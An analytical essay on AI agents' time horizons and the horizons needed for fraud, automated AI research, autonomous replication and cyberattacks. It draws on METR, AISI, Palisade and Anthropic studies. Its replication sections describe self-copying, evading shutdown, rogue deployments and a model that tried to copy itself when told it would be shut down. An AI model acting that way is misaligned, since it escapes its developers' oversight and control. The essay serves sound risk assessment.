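*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the simplest alternative. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, perhaps because longer tasks contain more subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The success rate then halves with every additional 16 hours of task length. A Weibull curve is more flexible and lets the chance of failing per minute fall as tasks get longer.

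| Curve | 40-hour task | 160-hour task | At least one success in ten independent attempts at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, horizons of 16 h (50%) and 3.1 h (80%) | 32% | 12.5% | 74% |
| Weibull, same two horizons | 27% | 3% | 29% |
| Constant failure rate, 50% horizon of 16 h | 18% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Logistic, horizons of 12 h (50%) and 5 h (80%) | 13% | 1.6% | 15% |

The constant-rate curve fits this model worst, since it implies an 80% horizon of about 5 hours instead of 3.1. The Weibull curve is harder to rule out, because in METR's tests it predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting about as well as the logistic curve did. A regulator therefore can't determine from the data whether ten attempts would give 74% or 29%.

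The last row shows what happens if the two readings are slightly off. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative fits lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The changes in the last row are smaller, but they still cut the success rate on 160-hour tasks to about an eighth. For tasks of that length, the curve alone can't show whether success is likely or remote. The 40-hour column changes much less, so a regulator can use it cautiously.

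The benchmark's tasks may also differ from the hazard. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether severe AI risks will materialise. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents compete or cooperate, and few tasks penalise mistakes. The objection applies strongly to the fraudsters' 40-hour job, because a bank is working against them, and weakly to building a website. It is a good reason to measure success on tasks that resemble the hazard, but "almost nothing" is an overstatement for hazards that consist largely of programming.

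For AI research, Naam estimates that agents manage 80% success on real in-house tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates. Part of this gap may arise because the in-house tasks are timed on insiders, who work faster than METR's contractors. If a similar gap held for fraud, a required horizon based on insiders' times would be far too low on METR's scale.

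### When trying again helps

The 74% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, and the evidence is against this. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A success rate of 12.5% on 160-hour tasks may therefore mean that the agent can do roughly one such task in eight and will keep failing at the others.

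*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much this matters. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, and the agreement between repeated runs shows how widely difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. The paper cites an analysis of METR's data in which the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding in a single run. If runs were independent and followed the 16-hour model's curve, it would be about seven times shorter.

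Putting the observed ratio into Zhao's model cuts the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a 160-hour task from 74% to about 23%. For the whole fraud, the 16-hour model's chance drops from 23% to about 7%, if success at building the site and success at keeping it running are unrelated. These estimates may be too low. Zhao notes that runs launched together can share technical faults, which makes their results more alike, and culprits can also vary their instructions or switch to another model. If a regulator considers even a 7% chance plausible enough, the required horizon for this fraud is at most 16 hours, well below the 40 hours found above.

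Retrying works for a task like guessing a copied file's password, where success is obvious and failure has few consequences. When an attempt alerts the victim or uses up scarce materials, the relevant measure is the success rate on the first attempt. A plan whose success becomes visible only months later also allows few retries, however few resources each one takes.

Dividing a task and retrying the pieces raises the chance of success more than retrying the whole task, provided someone can check each piece. The 16-hour model succeeds on 64% of 8-hour tasks, so it would almost never get all twenty pieces of the fraudsters' software right the first time. With up to five independent attempts at each piece, it would have about an 89% chance of finishing all twenty. That chance falls to about 1% if attempts at the same piece succeed or fail together as often as they do in METR's data, and the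 pieces differ in difficulty as much as METR's tasks do.

Even so, the agent would finish about sixteen of the twenty pieces. The programmer would have to write the other four herself, which would take about 33 hours on top of the designing and checking, instead of the original 160.

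## Automated AI research: what horizon it takes

The six steps apply most naturally to automated AI research, because much of the work is programming, which METR's tasks cover best. People worry about it mainly because AI that greatly accelerates the development of its successors could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that if people take less part in the research, they could lose the chance, and eventually the expertise, to notice and fix problems. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

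### Three milestones

Proposals often use "automated AI research" for three different things. AI may speed up human researchers, who still plan and check the work. It may complete whole research projects alone. Or each generation of AI may build a better one without people, so that progress sustains itself.

The usual argument is that the required horizon rises with each milestone. A researcher can delegate tasks that take a few hours, while a whole project takes weeks or months. Self-sustaining progress requires AI to do everything a research staff does, including deciding which projects to start.

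An invented example gives a sense of the distances. A researcher has a 40-hour job and splits it into ten 4-hour pieces for an agent. The splitting takes her 3 hours and checking takes half an hour per piece. When a piece fails, she does it herself. If p is the agent's chance of success on a 4-hour piece, her own working time in hours is:

T = 3 + 10 × 0.5 + 40 × (1 − p)

To work twice as fast, she has to cut T to 20 hours, so the agent must succeed on 70% of the pieces. If the agent's success curve is as steep as the 16-hour model's (k = 0.845), it needs a 50% horizon of about 11 hours.

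| Goal | Success rate needed | Required 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher works twice as fast | 70% on 4-hour pieces | 11 h |
| Researcher works four times as fast | 95% on 4-hour pieces | 130 h |
| Researcher works ten times as fast | impossible | none is enough |
| Agent does the whole job alone, half the time | 50% on the 40-hour job | 40 h |
| Agent does the whole job alone, four times in five | 80% on the 40-hour job | 206 h |

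A tenfold speed-up is impossible because splitting and checking the work takes 8 hours, which limits her to five times her old speed. METR made the same point about human attention in 2025. But her speed would double at a horizon of 11 hours, and a regulator who waits until agents can be trusted with the whole job, at 206 hours, would miss that.

The table also shows that the milestones can come out of order. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up less than the researchers do. If labour and experiment compute mattered equally, and progress grew with the square root of labour, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double the pace of progress. That would take a horizon of 130 hours, which is longer than the horizon the agent needs to do the whole job alone half the time.

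Research taste, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth trying, is another exception to the ordering by time horizon. An expert may need only minutes to see that an experiment is pointless, but a model that can manage year-long programming tasks could still lack this ability. Slow feedback, such as a training run that takes months, adds almost nothing to a time horizon but still delays progress.

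### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

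The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the data it saw. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys, amounts of code and spending on agents.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

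Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These models also make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue this.

The estimate is probably less certain than its confidence interval implies. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores are too low, the estimate overstates the acceleration.

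METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it today, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. At the low end of METR's range, the figure would be only 1.24 times.

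Staff told METR that AI mainly assists with research that people still direct. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

The staff's own estimates are much higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the strongest internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. Even if progress grew only with the square root of labour, a twelvefold gain would make it about 3.5 times as fast. Either staff greatly overestimate their gains, or experiments and other bottlenecks slow progress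 more than the square-root assumption implies. I expect some of both.

Other measures of productivity point to smaller gains. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) found a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of the work, and gave reasons to doubt even that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026) argues that the code figure still implies more than a doubling of researchers' total output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

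Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter test, which is whether the company would be indifferent between having AI and having staff who work four times as fast without it. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely, but it covers Mythos, not the newer internal models.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The answers are hypothetical, but they come from a different company and suggest a gain about as large as METR's estimate.

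Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The benchmark trend is public, but the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends heavily on trusting METR.

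METR also lists reasons it could be wrong, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces them in German. The acceleration could be smaller than it looks, because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

### Anthropic's threshold of two years in one

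METR's estimate almost exactly matches the threshold Anthropic set for itself, which was two years of progress in one year under its 2025 policy and is a doubled pace of progress under its current policy.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the company exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

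1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, while METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so no one can tell from these data which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Whoever decides how to handle a borderline result therefore effectively decides whether the threshold applies, and here that was Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Cotra went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

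Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to quantify. He defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stands against its policy, but did not say whether it had crossed the threshold.

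The result also depends on the period chosen for comparison. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes part of that faster trend. Today's pace could be well over double the 2018–2024 average in the 2025 policy.

Epoch AI's finding also shows that a new kind of model can sharply raise the pace of progress without AI doing the research. A doubled pace is therefore weak evidence of automation unless someone establishes the cause. Anthropic's current wording allows for this by requiring that automation be a plausible cause.

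### The horizon at which research sped up

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised it for overlooking the possibility that AI research would accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Six months later, METR reported roughly this kind of acceleration. A hazard that people expected from AI working autonomously at a long time horizon may therefore arise when AI assists researchers at a much shorter one.

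Published time horizons give a rough idea of how much shorter. When the faster growth began in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of just under five hours. By July 2026, when Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, the best reliable measurement was "at least 16 hours", for Claude Mythos Preview. The November figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours. On these figures, the pace doubled while the horizons of the best public models rose from about five hours to about a work-week.

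The true horizon may have been higher, because Anthropic's staff were using models unavailable to the public. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training three such models between July and October, and no one has published time horizons for them. The readings also come from two different task suites, and part of the early acceleration probably had other causes. The range is therefore too uncertain to give a precise required horizon.

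It still helps rule out some triggers. A regulator who wanted to act before the pace of research doubled would have been too late with a trigger set at a work-month on public models. A trigger at the one-year horizon that Kokotajlo associates with the automated coder would have come later still. Both figures may still be right for the milestones they describe, and a doubling doesn't contradict METR's 2025 assurance about a tenfold speed-up. But anyone who considers a doubling dangerous needs a trigger at about a workday, or one based on the pace of progress.

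### Research projects without people

Evidence that AI can complete research projects alone is much weaker. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which was relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

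The evaluation-design task is more relevant than the philosophy task, because designing evaluations is real AI research and METR's staff do it for a living, though they may also be demanding judges of work in their own field. Grading philosophical arguments is further from what an AI company needs. Neither result is strong evidence against the doubling at Anthropic, where people still supply the judgement, but both suggest that agents would struggle to choose worthwhile projects without people. A longer horizon on programming tasks would not necessarily make agents better at choosing projects.

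METR has also tried to measure research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. Unlike a time horizon, this measure includes the cost of experiments and gives credit for partial progress.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went to ideas that failed.

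Six models then started from the already highly optimised record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the highest would pay for 22 hours of human labour at METR's hourly rate. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but found many unoriginal.

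This test is hard because volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. It covers only one project, METR calls its human cost estimate very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since. It is still better evidence about independent research than a software benchmark, because the task is mostly finding an idea that works.

Results from inside OpenAI also suggest short autonomous horizons. In March, according to OpenAI, its agents completed only 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks and 13% of four- to eight-hour ones, against the 46% and 35% of October. Fitting the success curve to the middle of each range gives these rough horizons:

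| Month (2026) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 51 min | 13 min | 2% |
| October | 2 h 13 min | 16 min | 13% |

The curve is based on only two points, and everything outside two to eight hours is extrapolation. But the 80% horizon for October matches Naam's estimate of 16 minutes. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. In the table, the 50% horizon more than doubles in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changes. OpenAI's agents seem to be improving much faster at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones.

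Reliability matters less when a researcher checks the work, although checking can be laborious. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. They succeed at 69% of communication tasks, their best category, and 43% of tasks that involve building research infrastructure.

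### Progress that sustains itself

Once AI can do all the research, whether progress speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with a quantity r, the number of times the effective AI workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each further doubling of effort requires twice as much work as the last, but a workforce 2^r times as large is there to do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of:

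2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, the pace stays constant. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and progress gradually slows.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They stress that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

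The calculation assumes full automation, so it gives little indication of the horizon needed to reach it. While people still do some of the work, their share limits the speed-up, as the researcher's 8 hours of splitting and checking did in the example above. Longer horizons alone don't remove that limit. People also have to trust the agents enough to stop checking their work, and the agents need the research taste they lacked on METR's judgement tasks.

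A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the process even if research is fully automated. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unknown whether they do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at large scale, but they can already extrapolate from some very small ones.

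METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, data or computing power would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level.

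Training time limits how quickly a company can produce new generations of models, and time horizons don't measure this limit. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a company that needed a new run of that length for every generation could produce at most four a year, however capable its agents were. It might get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody yet knows how far that can go.

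## Autonomous replication: what horizon it takes

In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains money and computing power, runs copies of itself and keeps them running without its developer. This takes place outside the developer's control, unlike automated AI research, which would happen largely inside a company on computers that the company controls.

METR introduced the concept of autonomous replication in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The abilities involved include earning money, turning it into computing power, evading shutdown and adapting to new problems. METR's threshold doesn't require a system to be able to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. METR left theft out so that a test could still put an upper bound on the risk if someone else leaked or stole the weights, and perhaps retrained the model to be better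 at surviving.

According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper by the safety group Palisade Research, replication could start with people releasing a self-copying agent on purpose or with an agent copying itself on its own initiative. A person who releases an agent supplies the motive, the weights and the first computer, so that agent needs less ability than one that has to escape alone.

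### The longest task and the length of operation

Task length is an imperfect measure of this hazard. Setting up one copy may take only a few hours of skilled work, but the copy then has to keep running for weeks while equipment fails and people try to stop it. A time horizon describes the longest single task an agent can complete, whereas continued operation is a long series of mostly short tasks, and a single failure may end it.

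Suppose a copy meets one problem a day that could shut it down, and each would take a skilled person two hours to solve. To last 30 days, the copy has to solve 30 such problems in a row, so its chance of surviving is p^30, where p is its chance of solving one. For an even chance of surviving the month, p has to be 97.7%. On the success curve used earlier (k = 0.845), that requires a 50% horizon of about 170 hours, slightly more than a work-month, even though no single problem takes longer than two hours.

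Copying changes the result. If each surviving copy makes b new copies a day on average, the expected number of copies stays level when p × (1 + b) = 1. Below that pace the copies die out, and above it they multiply. On the same curve, the pace that exactly offsets the losses is:

b = (2/h)^k

| 50% horizon | Success on a two-hour problem | Chance that a lone copy lasts 30 days | Copying pace that offsets losses |
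|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h (workday) | 76% | 0.03% | one new copy every 3 days |
| 40 h (work-week) | 93% | 10% | one every 13 days |
| 160 h (work-month) | 98% | 48% | one every 41 days |

A single copy with a time horizon of one workday would almost certainly be gone within a month, but a group of such copies could persist if each made a new copy every three days. The horizon required for autonomous replication therefore depends heavily on how fast copies multiply relative to how fast people remove them, and time horizons measure neither rate.

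These invented figures probably overstate how well the agents would do, because they treat failures as independent. Copies of one model share weaknesses, so a countermeasure that stops one may stop them all, and defenders learn from each copy they catch. But some failures are not fatal, and a copy that can recover from a backup could survive with a lower success rate.

The longest single task also depends on the size of the model. A large model spread over many machines would need a set-up that survives hardware failures, and METR counts building one among jobs of more than 20 hours. A small model that fits on one machine could do without it.

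### Tests of the components

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 tests that measure the abilities replication requires. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping it there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

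Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install copies of themselves on new machines and keep access to those machines, the stages that continued operation depends on most. AISI judged models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected.

Arithmetic supports AISI's caution. If replication had four stages and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it succeeded at two stages 90% of the time and the other two only 30%, the average would still be 60%, but the chance of completing all four would fall to about 7%. A higher average score may add little to the danger if the gains come from stages that models already do well. AISI also reports success rates but not how long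 each test takes a human, so its results can't establish what time horizon replication requires.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, shows that the published evidence on autonomous replication is thin. It examined two studies from 2025 with conflicting results. Pan and colleagues tested a few integrated scenarios and found weak support for the ability to replicate, while Black and colleagues tested many separate subtasks and found that models fell short of it. Neither showed a model replicating for a sustained period, without human help, against a realistic chain of obstacles.

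Palisade's experiments came closer to a full sequence. Its agents broke into computers with planted security weaknesses and launched working copies of an openly available model on them. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian news report, gives success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4. In another run, a small model spread across four computers in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction.

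That time is how long the agent ran, so it doesn't directly measure the agent's time horizon. It also doesn't show how long the copies would have lasted, because Palisade stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. The setting was also easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

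The most recent results come from Anthropic, which studied whether models could spread among poorly secured household devices. In *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*, Gupta (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed. Anthropic expects small models to manage it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

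If Anthropic is right about small models, crude replication probably requires a much shorter time horizon than the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic expects models that replicate this way to spread slowly and to depend on insecure, widely available hardware. They might remain a nuisance without becoming large enough to threaten a country.

### The scale at which it matters

METR's November 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* considers how large a population of uncontrolled agents could become. It concludes that there don't seem to be decisive barriers to agents multiplying to thousands or millions of "human-equivalents", according to an excerpt on Longterm Wiki. METR had expected money and hardware to limit this growth, but changed its mind about both.

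METR calculated that agents with 5% of the market for one kind of business email scam would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also concluded that agents could obtain chips without having legal standing of their own. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert cybersecurity skills.

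METR's staff disagreed about whether agents that could barely replicate would ever reach a dangerous size, which the summary puts at more than 10,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 10,000 would cost $300 million, which the revenue in METR's example would roughly cover. However, METR assumed the 5% share and did not show that agents could win it. Agents would have to compete with existing criminals while banks and police responded to the losses.

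Surviving may require a very different time horizon from growing to thousands of chips. A few copies of an AI on neglected machines mostly need to solve short problems. A hidden organisation with thousands of chips has to run a criminal business, manage suppliers and keep its parts from exposing one another, and some of that work may be hard to divide into short tasks. A regulator worried about scale should estimate the horizon that work requires, but nobody appears to have measured how long the work takes.

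### A workday or a work-month

The case for warning about autonomous replication at a time horizon of one workday is that most of the component tasks are short and copying can make up for unreliability. Anthropic's results with small models support this case. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because copies spread over many machines can't all be shut down from one place.

In 2025, METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too low for rogue replication, which favours a much longer horizon. A trigger set at one workday would have applied to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Three months later, O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had made a language model spread this way outside a test.

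The disagreement is partly about the warning's purpose. A workday horizon is a reasonable point to start testing whether copies can survive, because the test takes time and the answer is unknown, but it would be a poor estimate of when large-scale replication becomes likely. A work-month is more plausible for a lone system that must support itself against active opposition, but it could be far too late if crude copies multiply quickly. The two horizons differ by a factor of 20, or about 16 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

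### Weights and motive

Time horizon might matter less than whether a model can get hold of its own weights. In Palisade's tests, Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen, an openly available model from Alibaba, because their own weights are not public. The results therefore show that the models have relevant skills, but don't show that they could copy themselves. O'Reilly pointed out that moving 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new machine would attract attention. For a closed model, good security around the weights could prevent replication at any time horizon, unless the model learned to defeat it.

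Open-weight models don't face this barrier. AISI cites an estimate, based on METR's time horizons, that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about eight months in 2025. If that gap still holds and the best closed model has a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, the best open models would then have a horizon of about 9 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 18 hours with a doubling time of seven months. Keeping weights secret would have delayed open access to a given horizon by less than a year. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them after a worrying test, so any trigger for an open model has to apply before release.

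It matters whether a model would try to replicate on its own initiative, but having no motive to replicate is weaker protection than having no access to its own weights, because people can instruct it to replicate. In December 2025, AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Palisade's paper notes that models have attempted it in controlled evaluations. Futurism describes one such case, in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after being told it would be shut down. Behaviour in a staged situation like this is weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted in ordinary use.

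METR later studied models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including unreleased ones, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that agents inside these companies had the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work on their own without anyone knowing.

A rogue deployment of this kind is much easier than replication in the outside world. The company already has the weights and the computers, so the agents don't need their own money or hardware. They also only need to survive until someone notices. The finding weakens the argument that agents lack a motive, but it doesn't show that the same agents could support themselves after leaving the company.

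### Measuring survival

Researchers could settle the dispute over the warning level by measuring how long copies survive and comparing the results with the models' time horizons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a recent test that is a step towards this. An agent has to keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. In an earlier version, the agent could maintain the service by expanding it in place. The new version tests whether the threat of termination leads the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

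Human defenders adapt in ways an automatic process doesn't, so a more informative test would have security staff try to remove the agents over several weeks. The agents would have the weights and a fixed budget inside an isolated network. Evaluators would record how often copies failed, how often they recovered and how quickly they made new copies. They would also time skilled people on the problems that ended each run. Evaluators should explicitly tell the agents to survive, so that the test measures ability separately from motive.

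Repeating this with models whose 50% horizons range from a few hours to a work-month would show where survival begins to rise. If copies outpaced the defenders at a workday horizon, the lower warning level would be right. If survival rose only near a work-month, METR's view would be much better supported. If models with similar horizons survived for very different lengths of time, a regulator would do better to base the rule on survival itself. Several weeks of work by skilled defenders would be expensive, and the result would apply only to defenders of about the same strength.

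## Cyberattacks: human solve times and the length of real intrusions

Nobody appears to have timed people on the longest jobs that large-scale replication would require, but researchers have thousands of timings for hacking because people do it competitively. These solve times run up to about a day. Security companies also publish figures on how long real intruders stay in a network before anyone notices, which can be more than a year. Only the solve times measure work, so the two sets of figures don't form a single scale for horizon bands. A regulator who converted the length of real intrusions into working hours could set the required horizon more than 50 times too high.

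### How long people take to solve hacking challenges

Most human solve times come from capture-the-flag contests. Teams look for weaknesses in practice systems and prove they succeeded by submitting a hidden string of text, the flag. A computer can check the flag, so evaluators can give the same challenges to an AI agent and score it the same way.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional-level contests. It rates each challenge by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took and ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved no challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes, but most of their attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded. First solve time was therefore a very good predictor of which challenges those models could solve.

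A challenge's first solve time is a poor guide to how long a typical expert would take. The first team to finish is the fastest of everyone who tried, and its members may have split the work. Suppose two-thirds of teams take between half and twice the median time, and the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve. The fastest of 100 teams would then take about 18% of the median time, so a challenge with a first solve time of 11 minutes would take the median team about an hour. The first solve time can also be too long. A team that works through the challenges in order may not open the last one for hours, and if the clock starts with the contest, that delay counts as solving time.

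In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) used solve times from a much larger group than just the winners. Their organisation, Palisade Research, ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, a March 2025 contest for which more than 8,000 human teams registered. They measured the time people took between first opening a challenge and submitting the flag. By this measure, AI had a 50% time horizon of about one hour of work for a median participant. The estimate changed with the share of top teams they treated as experts, but stayed at a similar order of magnitude.

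This clock doesn't stop for breaks, so someone who opens a challenge in the evening, sleeps and submits the flag the next morning seems to have worked all night. It also records no time for people who never found the flag, which makes the hardest challenges seem faster to solve than they are.

Results in the contest also depended heavily on the software around a model. The best AI agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's own three agents solved five, three and two. Palisade hadn't designed them to interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade had entered only its own agents, it would have found a much shorter time horizon for reasons unrelated to task length.

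Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by paying experts to do the tasks under observation. This is expensive, so they usually time experts on some tasks and rely on estimates for the rest.

### Estimates of cyber time horizons

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks, whose tasks take people from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months. Petrov and Volkov's estimate, published a few weeks earlier, was ten times longer.

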